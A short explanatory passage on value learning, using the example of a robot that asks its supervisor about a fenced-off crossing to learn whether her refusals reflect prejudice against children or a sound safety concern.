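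Designers can also mistake a sound reason for a prejudice. Suppose the supervisor refuses crossings whenever children are at the kerb. She may dislike children, or she may know that they sometimes run into the road. The robot could ask about a crossing where the children are behind a fence. If she approves, the objective should include the chance that somebody will step into the road but doesn't need to include age.
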